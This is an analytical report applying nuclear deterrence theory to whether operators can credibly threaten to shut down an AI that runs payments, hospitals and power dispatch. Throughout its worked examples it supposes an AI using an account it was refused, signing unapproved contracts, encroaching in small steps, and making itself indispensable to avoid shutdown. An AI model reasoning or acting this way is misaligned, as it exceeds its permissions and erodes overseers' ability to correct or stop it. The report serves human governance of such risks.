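# Credibility of threats to shut down AI when shutdown would be ruinous

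## What makes a threat to shut down an AI credible

A shutdown threat is a stated or understood intention to turn off an AI system if it crosses a given line. The threat is credible if the AI expects the people making it to carry it out. Here, "expects" means only that the system's choices depend on a prediction of what those people will do. There is little reason to doubt such a threat when the system is a chatbot that its users could do without for a few days, but there is more reason when so much depends on the system that turning it off would badly hurt whoever did it. Deterrence theory, which economists and strategists developed largely with nuclear war in mind, applies to this problem.

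Suppose one AI system runs a country's card payments, schedules supplies and beds for its hospitals, and decides minute by minute which of its power stations generate. Its operators discover it using an administrator account they had refused to give it. It has done no visible damage. If they turn it off, card payments stop, the hospitals go back to telephones and paper, and grid engineers have to balance the network by hand, which most of them have never done.

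Whether operators can shut down an AI is an engineering question, and the answer depends on where the system runs. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, regards a local cutoff as technically trivial and a global one as almost impossible (quoted in Hall, *What even is an AI kill switch?*, *Scientific American*, September 2026). But even a local cutoff may not work. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power.

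Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI that had escaped its operator's control. If private firms did not act voluntarily, they conclude, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. A bill in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). However, in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) finds it still unclear who would activate such kill switches and when that would be justified.

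The central credibility problem is whether the operators would actually shut the AI down. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because shutting a system down carries competitive and operational costs. A perfect switch and a perfect statute would not solve this problem, so the rest of this report assumes that the operators have both.

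### How deterrence works

*Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2021) defines deterrence as discouraging or restraining someone, usually a state, from taking an unwanted action. Deterrence requires several conditions at once and can fail if any one is missing. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay about states deterring one another's AI projects, lists seven conditions, which also apply fairly well to deterring an AI system.

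Three of the conditions for a credible threat concern the line the AI must not cross. The AI must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, it must know where the line is, and the operators must be able to see when it has been crossed. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) advised tying threats to overt acts and never to intentions, even if that means penalising people for carrying weapons instead of for using them. He reasoned that a vague limit gives both sides a way out, because the threatener and the target share an interest in finding that no violation quite occurred. "Do not use an account we refused you" is therefore a more usable line than "Do not become dangerous", which is open to interpretation. If a country's hospitals depend on the AI, its operators will be tempted to decide that it was merely misconfigured,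 and the AI may foresee this.

Detection matters more than the size of the penalty, at least among people. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reviewed the research on sanctions and crime and concluded that the perceived certainty of punishment does most to shape behaviour. For an AI, the corresponding quantity is the response probability, q, which is the AI's estimate of the chance that crossing the line will lead to shutdown. It depends on both whether the operators will notice and whether they will then act. If the AI gives its operators a 50% chance of noticing, and a 20% chance of acting once they have noticed, q is 10%. Better monitoring can at most double that figure, and raising it further requires convincing the AI that its operators are more willing to act.

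Capability and will are separate entries on MIRI's list, and an actor can easily have one without the other. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling remarked that nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France, even though the army was the same. He wrote that military planners traditionally study what an enemy can do, but that deterrence is about intentions, and the hardest part is communicating one's own.

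The last two conditions are that the threatened cost outweighs what the target stands to gain, and that the target responds to costs and benefits at all. The list should probably have a separate entry for assurance, the promise that no punishment follows if the target does not cross the line. Schelling argues that "One more step and I shoot" deters only because it implies that the speaker will not shoot if the other person stops. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, he says more generally that the pain has to appear to depend on the victim's behaviour.

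Myerson (2018) argues in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the probability of punishment after a provocation minus the probability of punishment without one. For a shutdown threat, this difference is q − r, where q is the AI's estimate of the chance that its operators will shut it down if it misbehaves and r is its estimate of the chance that they will shut it down even if it behaves. If an AI puts q at 70% but sees a 65% chance that a newer model will replace it by the end of the year whatever it does, the difference is only 5 percentage points. If q is 30% and r is zero, the difference is 30 points. Operators who are hesitant to carry out the threat can therefore deter better than ruthless ones who retire every system on schedule, provided the hesitant operators reliably leave well-behaved systems running.

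Myerson expects weaker nations to have more trouble proving their resolve and stronger ones more trouble proving their restraint. The operators in the example plausibly have both problems. They depend on the system, which makes their resolve doubtful. Their restraint is doubtful too, because they hold all the formal power over the system and nothing obliges them to keep it running.

The example is also complicated by the AI already having the account. Persuading it not to take the next step is deterrence, but getting it to give the account back is harder and requires what Schelling called compellence, a threat meant to make someone act. Someone making a deterrent threat can wait indefinitely for the other side to move, whereas a compellent threat needs a deadline, and the threatener often has to start the punishment and keep it up until the target gives in. The threatener must be able to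 bear the punishment for that long, so operators who cannot stand three days without payments are badly placed to compel anything this way.

### Punishment and denial

In *An introduction to deterrence by denial*, Rushby (2025) recounts that Glenn Snyder defined two kinds of deterrence in 1960. Deterrence by punishment discourages an act by threatening harm afterwards, while deterrence by denial does so by making the act unlikely to succeed. Snyder's example of denial was an army able to block an invader from gaining territory.

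The threat of a shutdown can work by denial or by punishment, depending on when the shutdown would come. Suppose an AI wants the administrator account so that it can sign twenty-year fuel contracts in its operators' name. If they would shut it down before it signs, it can expect to gain nothing, which is denial. Once it has signed, the contracts stand even if it is shut down, so a shutdown can only punish it.

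Their reasons for pulling it would be quite different, though. Call what humans lose by turning the system off the shutdown cost, S, including the loss of every service that depends on it. Call the harm still to come that a shutdown would prevent the avoidable loss, L. Before the signature, L includes everything the contracts would cost. After it, that harm no longer counts, because no shutdown can undo it, and operators who go ahead anyway pay S largely for the sake of having meant what they said. (The argument that shutdown threats are empty solves this comparison of S and L as a game.)

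Mazarr reports that most classic studies rate denial as inherently more reliable than punishment. An aggressor can plainly see forces standing in its path, but it can persuade itself that the defender will shrink from the risks of punishing it. This carries over to shutdown only in part. Military denial is reliable because the obstacle is already in place, and for an AI the nearest equivalent is an access control that blocks the request. A shutdown used for denial still needs somebody to decide on it quickly and accept S. There is a better motive for shutting down to deny than to punish, but both depend on somebody going through with it.

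### Threats, warnings and promises

Schelling distinguished between two kinds of statement that people ordinarily call threats. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving what Schelling called a warning, since he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would plainly prefer not to shoot if it came to that. A warning conveys true information about what the speaker already wants, but a threat, to be credible, needs a commitment, real or faked, that changes what the speaker would do when the time came.

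By this test, "we will turn you off" is a warning when S is smaller than L and a threat when S is larger. It is a warning when the operator has a standby system, but the same sentence becomes a threat as banks and hospitals come to rely on the AI.

A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Schelling argued this at length against two game theorists, Luce and Raiffa, who had defined plausible threats roughly as those that would hurt the target more. A pedestrian can stop a truck by stepping in front of it, even though a collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver. The operators therefore need to make the AI believe they would shut it down. They don't need to show that a shutdown would be worse for the AI than for the country, and there is no obvious way to compare the two.

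A promise has its costs on the other side. Schelling observed that whoever makes a successful promise has to pay for it, whereas a threat has to be paid for only if it fails. If the AI behaves for ten years, the threat costs the operators nothing in all that time, while the assurance has obliged them to keep a system they might have liked to replace. Schelling has a small game in which the threat is useless without the promise. His players are called only Row and Column. Put the operators and the AI in their places, let the AI choose first, and the payoffs (higher is better) are these:

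| | Operators leave it running | Operators shut it down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI crosses the line | AI 5, operators 2 | AI 1, operators 1 |
| AI stays behind the line | AI 4, operators 4 | AI 0, operators 5 |

The operators' best outcome, worth 5 to them, is in the bottom right cell, where they retire a well-behaved system in an orderly way. If they make no commitments, the AI crosses the line and gets 5, because the operators prefer 2 to 1 and leave it on. If they commit firmly to shutting it down for crossing, but promise nothing else, it still crosses, because crossing is worth 1 to it and behaving is worth 0, since they would retire it anyway. The AI stays behind the line only if the operators also make a binding promise to leave a well-behaved system running, which makes behaving worth 4 to it. The operators then get 4, which is one less than their best outcome but two more than they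 get with no commitments.

### From one credential to a whole data centre

In practice, S depends heavily on what the operators turn off. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a November briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sorts possible interventions by the level of the technology they act on, from hardware and buildings up to software and communications. It finds both targeted and broad interventions at each level. For example, a network intervention can temporarily block a single address or sever the connections among many, and an infrastructure intervention can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre.

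In the example, the narrowest step is to revoke the credential for the stolen account, and nothing else has to stop. A wider step suspends the AI's control of power dispatch but leaves payments and hospitals alone. Stopping the model everywhere halts all three services. Disconnecting the data centres that host it halts them too, and also cuts off other customers in the same buildings. Broader steps cause more collateral damage because unrelated services share chips, cables and power supplies with the AI.

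Threats to take narrow steps are easy to believe because those steps cause little disruption, but they suit milder incidents. Feldgoise and colleagues write that address filtering or a block on access may be enough against a person misusing a commercial model. An agent that has escaped its contained environment without its operator noticing may call for several broader measures at once. To choose well, people also need to know where the incident originates and which measure would stop it with the least disruption, and they may not know this in the first hour. Operators are left with the threat of a ruinous shutdown when they cannot find a narrow measure that works, or cannot trust one.

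A threat's credibility also depends on who can carry it out. The party with technical control at a given level, which the CSET briefing calls the intervention owner, may be a cloud company or a network provider rather than the AI's developer or owner. Whether a shutdown would happen can then depend on one firm's willingness to do it, and that firm's losses may be much larger or smaller than the country's.

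### What the problem assumes

The credibility of a shutdown threat matters only if the AI has aims that a shutdown would frustrate. The usual argument for expecting such aims is that most goals are impossible to achieve once the system is off, so staying on is useful for nearly any of them. This doesn't require the AI to fear death. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) traces the idea to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and quotes Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead".

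The argument that AI systems will resist shutdown is popular, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines informal and formal versions of it and finds that they need substantial further assumptions and evidence. Developers might also try to remove any aversion to shutdown. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) considers giving an AI the goal of being shut down, with useful work as a secondary objective or as a condition of being shut down. Such a system would welcome shutdown, so a threat to leave it running would deter it better than a threat to turn it off. This design could still fail, because an agent that confuses reward with progress towards reward might, according to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, stay on indefinitely to keep collecting credit for its steps towards shutdown.

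The AI must also be able to anticipate human choices. Schelling compared threatening someone who does not understand the threat to telling a new puppy that you will beat it to death if it wets the floor. An AI that cannot represent the threat will ignore it, even if the operators mean it. One that understands the threat but predicts people poorly may believe a bluff, which still serves the operators' purpose. Credibility becomes a problem when the AI understands the threat and can also work out what the operators would lose by carrying it out.

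Finally, the AI must not yet be able to prevent the shutdown. If it can, its operators' willingness to shut it down doesn't matter. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* raises this objection to any plan to wait for signs of dangerous capability and then switch the system off, since by the time the signs appear it may be too late. Colgan and colleagues, approaching the problem from engineering, also describe a limited window for shutdown. They think people would most want to cut the power to a moderately dangerous system on hardware they can identify. No one knows how long that window would last. A system good enough at prediction to see through its operators' reluctance may not be far from one that can stop them from shutting it down.

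## The view that the threat is empty

On the most pessimistic view, people can no longer credibly threaten to shut down an AI once they depend on it heavily enough. They still have the switch and the legal right to use it. But when the AI does what the threat was meant to prevent, they will compare the harm a shutdown would cause with the harm it would avert, find that the shutdown would do more harm, and leave the system on. An AI that foresees this has no reason to comply.

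*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence will fail against a powerful AI outside human control, but because such a system is unlikely to weigh threats and costs as a human adversary would. The view that the threat is empty instead assumes that the AI weighs them well, and so can predict that humans, who also weigh the costs, would not carry out a ruinous shutdown.

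### A game with two moves

Suppose the AI that runs payments, hospitals and power dispatch signs a long fuel contract without approval. That contract costs the country 4 (billion, say), and the further contracts it would go on to sign would cost another 12. Turning the system off would cost 20. The AI moves first, and either complies or crosses the line. If it crosses, the humans either shut it down or tolerate it. With invented figures for what each outcome is worth to the AI, the payoffs are these:

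| Outcome | AI | Humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI complies | 0 | 0 |
| AI crosses, humans tolerate it | 5 | −16 |
| AI crosses, humans shut it down | −10 | −24 |

The 4 already lost on the first contract appears in both of the last two rows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The humans shut down only if the avoidable loss, L, is larger than the shutdown cost, S. Here L is 12 and S is 20, so they don't shut down.

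Backward induction solves the game from its last move. If the AI has crossed, the humans get −16 from tolerating it and −24 from shutting it down, so they tolerate it. The AI can work this out, so it expects 5 for crossing and 0 for complying, and it crosses. A harsher penalty, such as −1,000 for the AI instead of −10, would not change its choice, because it does not expect to be shut down.

A lower S would change the result. If the operators had kept a standby system that cut S to 8, shutting down would leave them at −12 and tolerating would leave them at −16, so they would shut down. The AI would then comply, because defying them would leave it at −10 and complying would leave it at 0. The argument therefore applies only to shutdown threats where S is larger than L.

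L excludes harm already suffered, so it would be zero if the AI were never going to cross the line again. Operators would seldom estimate it at zero, because one violation is evidence that another may follow. But they might estimate it at well below the damage they had just suffered, and a public that wanted the AI punished for that damage would find the calculation hard to accept.

### Selten's test, and the chain store

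The same game has another solution, in which the threat works. Suppose the humans plan to shut the AI down if it crosses, and the AI complies. The AI does better by complying than by being shut down, and the humans lose nothing by keeping their plan, because they never have to act on it. Neither side can gain by changing its own plan alone, so these plans are a Nash equilibrium. Anyone who hopes a shutdown threat will work because nobody will ever have to carry it out has something like this in mind.

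The weakness is that the humans' plan includes a move they would not want to make if the time came. Marek Kamiński, in a history of backward induction, writes that Schelling's idea of an "incredible threat" was intuitive but proved hard to formalise. He credits the economist Reinhard Selten with a suitable definition in 1965, called subgame perfection. A subgame is whatever remains of a game from some point onwards. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if each player's plan is the best available in every subgame, including those the players never reach if they all stick to their plans. After a crossing, the humans do better to tolerate it, so the plan to shut down fails Selten's test. In the only equilibrium that passes, the AI crosses and the humans tolerate it.

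The operators might reply that they will face this choice more than once, so they could accept the loss the first time and shut the system down to deter every later AI from misbehaving. Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox* (working paper 1974, journal article 1978) uses an example to show what is wrong with this reply. A chain store operates in several markets, and in each one in turn, a rival decides whether to enter. The chain can fight the rival, at a loss to both, or share the market. Sharing is better for the chain in any single market, but fighting early on might keep the other rivals out.

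*Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, works through the case of twenty markets. In the last market, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market. The rivals all know this, so the chain would gain nothing by building a reputation for fighting in the nineteenth market, and it shares that one too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first, so all twenty rivals enter.

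In the AI version, twenty regional AI systems take the place of the rivals and go into service one after another. For each system that crosses, the operators lose 20 (S) if they shut it down and 12 (L) if they tolerate it. They might accept the extra loss of 8 from shutting down the first system if this deterred the other nineteen. But the twentieth system will cross whatever happened before, because the operators will have no later systems to deter and so no reason to shut it down. The nineteenth will then cross too, since shutting it down would not deter the twentieth, and the same reasoning extends back to the first. If everyone reasons this way, shutting down the first system adds 8 to the operators' losses without deterring any of the others.

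Selten did not take this as advice to chain stores. He called the result a paradox because he did not expect well-informed players to behave as the theory implied, and he thought that explaining real behaviour would need a theory of limited rationality. He also warned against reading the story as a model of a real situation. Trockel (1986) describes the tension well: Selten found it plausible that the chain could deter its rivals, and the formal analysis of his own game did not confirm it. The unravelling also requires everyone to know which market is the last, and operators have no idea how many AI systems will come after the present one. The argument is therefore weaker against reputation than it is against a single threat. (Later economists rescued reputation by giving the rivals some doubt about the chain's motives, an idea that belongs to the view that a doubtful threat still works.)

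### Ten small steps

So far the AI has crossed the line in one move. It can also go a little way at a time. Suppose there are ten steps, each of which costs the humans 3, and S is 20. A step might be one more class of spending that the AI approves without asking anyone. All ten would cost 30, which is more than S, so the humans would rather turn the system off than suffer the whole series. But L shrinks with every step they let pass:

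| After step | Harm already done | Avoidable loss (L) | Total loss if humans shut down now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 27 | 23 |
| 2 | 6 | 24 | 26 |
| 3 | 9 | 21 | 29 |
| 4 | 12 | 18 | 32 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 35 |

After step three, L is 21 and shutting down the AI is still barely worthwhile. After step four, L is 18, and from then on shutdown is no longer worthwhile, although the switch still works. The humans will have lost 12 by then and will go on to lose another 18, without having made a bad decision at any point after the third step.

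Humans who foresaw all ten steps would shut the system down after the first, for a total loss of 23, instead of waiting and losing 26, 29 or the full 30. If the AI can only take all the steps or none and expects this response, it takes none.

An AI that can stop partway does better to take two steps and then stop. The third step would get it turned off, because the humans know that if they allow it, they will have no reason to resist the other seven. After the second step they expect no more, so shutdown would avoid no further loss and they leave the system on. With these figures, the humans lose 6 to an encroachment they fully foresee. To get the whole 30, the AI needs them to doubt that it will continue, or S to rise in the meantime.

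The humans will almost certainly have some doubt about whether the AI will continue. Suppose that after the first step they think it will either take the other nine or stop for good. Shutting it down is then better than leaving it alone only if they put the chance of its continuing above 74%, because 74% of 27 is 20. After the second step they need to be 83% sure, and after the third 95%. After the fourth, shutdown is worse even if they are certain the AI will continue. Each step is evidence that more are coming, but it also raises how sure they need to be. Waiting for one more step before deciding will often seem prudent, but they can do it only twice before shutdown stops being the better choice.

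Strategists had the same worry about Berlin. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined a United States with an excellent deterrent against direct attack and very little else. He thought such a country would be very unlikely to go to war if the Russians gradually increased pressure on the city. Its negotiators would hint that it might do something very violent, but they would be afraid to give details because no specific threat would be credible. Similarly, if an operator noticed an unauthorised payment and could threaten only a national shutdown, it would probably warn of "serious consequences" without saying what they were.

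### How dependence raises the cost

S is unlikely to stay at 20 as the AI takes these steps. If S rises by 4 between one step and the next, it reaches 24 after the second step and equals L, so a shutdown is worthwhile only at the first step. If S is already above 27 when the AI takes its first step, a shutdown is never worthwhile. An AI with long-term plans of this kind would therefore benefit from being extremely useful for several years first, because that would raise S. An AI with no such plans would be just as useful, so the operators could not tell the two apart by the quality of the service.

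Oliver Sourbut's *Can't we just unplug it?* grew out of a question about dangerous AI from British Foreign Office staff. He lists several properties that make a system hard to unplug, including speed, redundancy and the ability to defend itself. Speed and redundancy make a shutdown harder to carry out, whereas dependence on the system makes people less willing to attempt one. He compares this dependence to an organisation being "too big to fail", meaning its failure would do too much collateral damage to allow. This damage is S in the two-move game.

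Sourbut thinks a second effect may matter more. People who value what a shutdown would damage, whether as a livelihood, a comfort or a necessity, have some incentive to oppose it. Dependence on AI therefore creates opposition to a shutdown as well as making one more damaging. Hospital managers who have let their scheduling staff go will argue against a shutdown, and so will a bank that has closed its old payments system. Sourbut also expects resistance from people who are emotionally attached to AI systems or concerned for their welfare, perhaps as much as from those who depend on them economically. If this forecast is right, an estimate of S that counts only lost output will be too low.

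Dependence may also grow without anyone deciding that it should. In a March 2026 post about research on repeated use of AI systems, Kim suggests that such use appears to reduce both an operator's critical distance from a system and their ability to tolerate its absence. Sourbut points out that developers have an incentive to make products people depend on while they compete for market share.

In the most extreme cases, S is very hard to quantify. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that if AI is built into power grids, communication networks and the financial system, shutting it down might be impossible without disrupting civilisation. One scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a fully automated economy that people can no longer operate or maintain themselves. If the AI stopped working for any reason, they would have to rebuild with their own labour, and humanity's survival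 would depend on the state of the world at that moment. People who threatened to turn off such an AI would be threatening something close to collective suicide.

This problem can be avoided. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, observe that an organisation may keep its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, yet find intervention increasingly difficult because it lacks a workable alternative. They add that independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested switchover procedures can all reduce the damage from a shutdown. In the ten-step example, a fallback that cut S from 20 to 8 would keep a shutdown worthwhile up to the seventh step instead of the third. However, the fallback has to be independent of the AI it replaces, and organisations will face yearly proposals to cut spending on keeping people in practice at work they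 no longer do.

### The precedent of massive retaliation

The United States once relied on a threat of this kind. In *The Evolution of Foreign Policy*, a speech he gave as secretary of state, John Foster Dulles (1954) announced that the country would depend mainly on "massive retaliatory power" instead of trying to match communist armies wherever they might attack. The policy was partly meant to save money, since Dulles wanted "a maximum deterrent at a bearable cost" and argued that preparing to fight everywhere with every kind of weapon would be ruinous. Operators make a similar saving when they rely on a master switch instead of paying for fallbacks and narrow controls.

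Critics soon objected that the threat did not suit most of the things it was supposed to prevent. According to the obituary *William W. Kaufmann* (2009), the most elaborate critique was *The Requirements of Deterrence*, a November 1954 monograph by Kaufmann, then a political scientist at Princeton. He argued that the threat would stop being credible once the Soviet Union had enough nuclear weapons to fire back, and that the United States could defend many places without nuclear weapons. As Soviet forces grew, an American president facing an invasion of Western Europe without enough conventional troops would have to choose between suicide and surrender. The monograph delighted the US Army, whose chiefs were looking for a way to justify keeping their service, but Kaufmann's argument could still be right even though it served their interests.

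By the end of the decade, the American war plan called for the Strategic Air Command to launch its entire arsenal of 3,423 weapons if the Soviets invaded any part of the free world, even without using a nuclear weapon. Planners expected this to kill 285 million Russians and Chinese. Kaufmann, who later helped revise the plan, told the National Security Archive in *Interview with Professor William Kaufmann* (1996) that it was "so completely horrifying" that a president would have found it extremely difficult to order. America's allies had noticed, and were complaining more and more vehemently that they could no longer count on the plan.

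The historical record supports a narrower claim than "ruinous threats are empty". In *A Strategy of Flexible Response* (1972), Witteried judged that massive retaliation had little deterrent value against low-level or ambiguous threats. But he thought it had been reasonably effective in Western Europe, where the stakes were so high that the American threat was relatively believable. The two-move game gives the same result, since a large enough L justifies even a very large S. Witteried's judgement is hard to test, because nobody can observe whether invasions would have happened without the threat. Still, it suggests that a master switch might deter an AI from seizing the power grid but not from making unauthorised contracts.

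*Observations on Massive Retaliation* (1954), a critique that Teaching American History reprints, predicted that the new policy would increase the temptation to drop the atomic bomb. The country had been able to respond to local aggression by doing nothing, resisting locally or using atomic bombs, and the policy reduced its ability to resist locally. This is a reason to doubt that the threat is empty. People with only one drastic measure may use it more readily than a calculation of S and L would suggest, because the alternative is to be seen doing nothing.

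The analogy is also loose because the operators have more control over S than the Americans did. American S was high because the Soviet Union could retaliate, which the Americans had limited power to change. The operators can lower their S by handing over less to the AI, since what they have handed over is the reason it is high.

### What the argument takes for granted

The AI in the game knows S and L exactly, but its operators may have only a rough idea of them. Grid engineers who have never balanced the network by hand, for example, do not know how badly the first day would go. Rosenthal, writing about Selten's paradox in 1981, proposed that players should assign a probability to every later choice in a game and then reason backwards. An AI that did this would estimate the probability, q, that its operators would respond to a violation, rather than conclude that they would tolerate it,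 and even a fairly low q might deter it. Overconfidence could instead encourage a violation. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), opponents escalated because they were confident that one model would stay passive.

The game also treats "the humans" as a single player who adds up all the costs. Sourbut asks who the "we" is that would unplug the AI, and so far there is no settled answer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a clear chain of command for shutting down AI among its open research questions. If several parties share the decision, the totals may not predict what happens. Suppose S is 20 and L is 18, so the country as a whole would do better to tolerate the violation. A regulator that would bear only 1 of the 20, but would be blamed for 5 of the 18, would shut the system down anyway. Now suppose L is 21, so a shutdown would be worthwhile for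 the country, but it needs the finance ministry's consent. The ministry would refuse if it had to bear 12 of the shutdown cost and only 4 of the loss from tolerating the violation.

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) takes this idea further by modelling an adversary that faces a coalition. The coalition makes no strategic choice of its own, because its institutional design, including its voting rule, settles how it will respond. An AI facing such a body has to predict a procedure, and a knowledge of S and L may not help it much. Single officials are not perfect calculators either. They may shut a system down out of anger or principle, or because they panic. Kamiński notes that experiments have greatly diminished the appeal of backward induction in some games. (Whether people would in fact carry out a costly shutdown is a separate question, with evidence of its own.)

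Finally, the argument works only if L is finite and the people deciding agree on roughly how large it is. Somebody who thinks the violation might lead to human extinction may put L at a million on the scale where S is 20. For that person, a shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of the catastrophe is greater than 1 in 50,000. Frazier cites a September 2026 poll in which six in ten American adults rated the risk that AI will someday destroy humanity as at least moderate. A cabinet divided in the same way would disagree about L by a factor of thousands.

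A very large L does not necessarily make the threat work, either. If a 1 in 50,000 chance of catastrophe is enough to justify shutting the system down, the operators may well have had reason to do so before it misbehaved. An AI that expects them to act on such small risks will think a shutdown likely even if it behaves, so it will see little to gain by behaving.

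## The view that a doubtful or limited threat still works

An AI that is fairly sure its operators would back down still takes a risk by crossing the line. In the two-move game, the AI gained 5 from crossing if its operators tolerated it and lost 10 if they shut it down. It crossed because it put the chance of a shutdown at zero. If it had put that chance at 40%, it would have expected to lose 1 by crossing (60% of 5, minus 40% of 10), so it would have complied. On this view, people can deter an AI with a threat they probably would not carry out, or with a smaller one they probably would.

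### How small a chance is enough

Let g be what the AI gains from a violation that its operators tolerate, and k what it loses from a shutdown, both measured against what it gets by complying. Crossing the line is then worth (1 − q)g − qk to it, where q is the response probability. This is less than nothing, and the threat works, when

q > g / (g + k)

If g is 1 and k is 9, any chance of shutdown above 10% is enough for the threat to work. If g and k are both 5, the chance must be above 50%. Schelling derived the same threshold in *The Strategy of Conflict*. He set the target's gain at 1 and its loss at X, which gives 1/(1 + X).

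The size of the penalty matters here, unlike under backward induction. If the AI lost 1,000 from a shutdown instead of 10, the threshold in the two-move game would fall from 33% to about 0.5%. The threshold also depends on how sure the AI is that behaving will prevent a shutdown. If it sees a chance r of being shut down even when it behaves, the threshold rises to (g + rk)/(g + k). With g = 1, k = 9 and r = 20%, the AI must see a 28% chance of shutdown for misbehaving before it complies.

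Schelling also gave a reason to keep q below 100%. Some threats fail for reasons unrelated to their credibility, for instance because the target misunderstood them or wanted something nobody had guessed. Suppose an AI's operators would lose 200 from a shutdown and 16 from a tolerated violation (4 of it before anyone can respond), and there is a 10% chance that the AI will commit the violation whatever they threaten. With no threat, the AI commits the violation and they lose 16. If they bind themselves to a certain shutdown, they lose 204 one time in ten, or 20.4 on average, which is worse than making no threat. But if the AI faces a 40% chance of shutdown, which is above its 33% threshold, their average loss is only about 9.

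This calculation assumes that the 10% stays the same however likely the shutdown is. Schelling compared this to a world with two kinds of burglar: those who steal for money and respond to the odds, and those who steal for fun and don't. If burglars vary more smoothly than that, each increase in the odds deters a few more of them. Operators who can only guess at an AI's g and k should probably aim well above the threshold they calculate.

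### What an AI stands to lose

How large k is depends on what the AI is trying to achieve. With invented figures, and the same small gain from crossing each time:

| The AI's situation | g | k | Chance of shutdown needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its aims take decades, and it can pursue them while obeying | 1 | 9 | over 10% |
| It has the same aims, but a copy elsewhere would carry on most of the work | 1 | 1 | over 50% |
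| It has one job, which will be nearly finished by Friday | 1 | 0.25 | over 80% |

An AI that already gets most of what it wants from running the hospitals would be foolish to risk that for one fuel contract. It risks much less if it expects a successor with the same aims to take over. An AI that cannot pursue its aims at all while obeying would lose almost nothing by being switched off, because obedience is worth about as little to it.

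Critics have raised the same objection to a plan for states to deter one another from building superintelligent AI by threatening sabotage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote the critics' argument that a state loses its project whether it halts the project itself or a rival wrecks it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, since a state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting its project and would have less left for research. That reply doesn't carry over well to shutdown threats, because operators would take little comfort from an AI that put its effort into protecting itself from shutdown.

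### Doubt about what the operators will do

Even when S is larger than L, q may be above zero. One reason is that the AI may not know what figures its operators will use. Suppose L is 12, and the AI thinks their estimate of S could be anywhere from 5 to 35, with every figure equally likely. They will shut it down if their estimate is below 12, so q is about 23%. That is enough to deter an AI with a 10% threshold, even though its best guess of their estimate, 20, implies that they would tolerate the violation.

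For a doubtful threat to work, the doubt has to come from something more than the operators' silence about whether they would shut the AI down. Schelling thought the advice to "keep the enemy guessing" was misconceived if the response remained a free choice. The Russians could guess that the Americans would prefer not to strike back, and an American refusal to commit would seem to confirm that guess.

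### A reputation for resolve

Selten's chain store could not deter its rivals because they all knew it disliked fighting. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, kept his game but let the rivals think there was a small chance that the chain enjoyed fighting. An ordinary chain then has a reason to fight early challengers, because each fight sustains that suspicion. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reached a similar result in a companion article, using models with more institutional detail.

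The twenty regional AI systems would suspect that their operators might be people who shut down any system that crosses, on principle, whatever the consequences. In the harder case, where g equals k, the last system complies only if it puts the chance of principled operators above 50%. The one before it complies at anything above 25%, because even ordinary operators might shut it down to convince the last system that they are principled. The threshold halves again with each earlier system.

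In Kreps and Wilson's example, the systems start with a 10% suspicion that the operators are principled. With twenty systems, the first seventeen would comply and the eighteenth would cross. Ordinary operators would then shut it down one time in three. If they did, the nineteenth would raise its estimate that they were principled to 25%. If they did not, the last two systems would know the operators were ordinary, and both would cross. When k is nine times g, a suspicion of only one in 500 would be enough to make all but the last two systems comply.

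The model assumes that the gain from deterring one more challenger exceeds the loss from one fight. The earlier figures for the regional systems meet this condition, since a shutdown adds 8 to the operators' losses and each later system they deter saves them 12. But if S were 200, a shutdown would add 188, and they would have to deter sixteen later systems to make up for that.

A single tolerated violation also destroys the operators' reputation for following through. A system that has been shut down cannot learn from the experience, so the lesson has to reach other systems, perhaps through news reports in their training data. In a second version of the model, Kreps and Wilson give a single repeat challenger a reputation of its own to protect, and both sides may keep fighting at a loss in the hope that the other will give up first. A family of systems built from one AI model might behave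 like that challenger, and few countries could withstand many rounds of shutdown.

### Anger

Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* includes an example from the economist Robert Frank, in which a farmer wants to stop his neighbour's cattle from straying into his wheat. He cannot convincingly threaten to sue, because a lawsuit would cost more than the damage. For him, as for the operators, S is larger than L. But the threat works if the neighbour knows that the farmer has a temper and would sue anyway.

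Hirshleifer (1984), in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, and Frank, in a 1988 book, treated emotions as a kind of commitment. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, summarises Frank's claim that anger makes people punish a cheat even when they calculate that doing so would leave them worse off. The review article *Emotions as strategic signals* rejects the game theory on which Frank built this account. But deterrence requires only that people sometimes punish at a loss, whatever the explanation.

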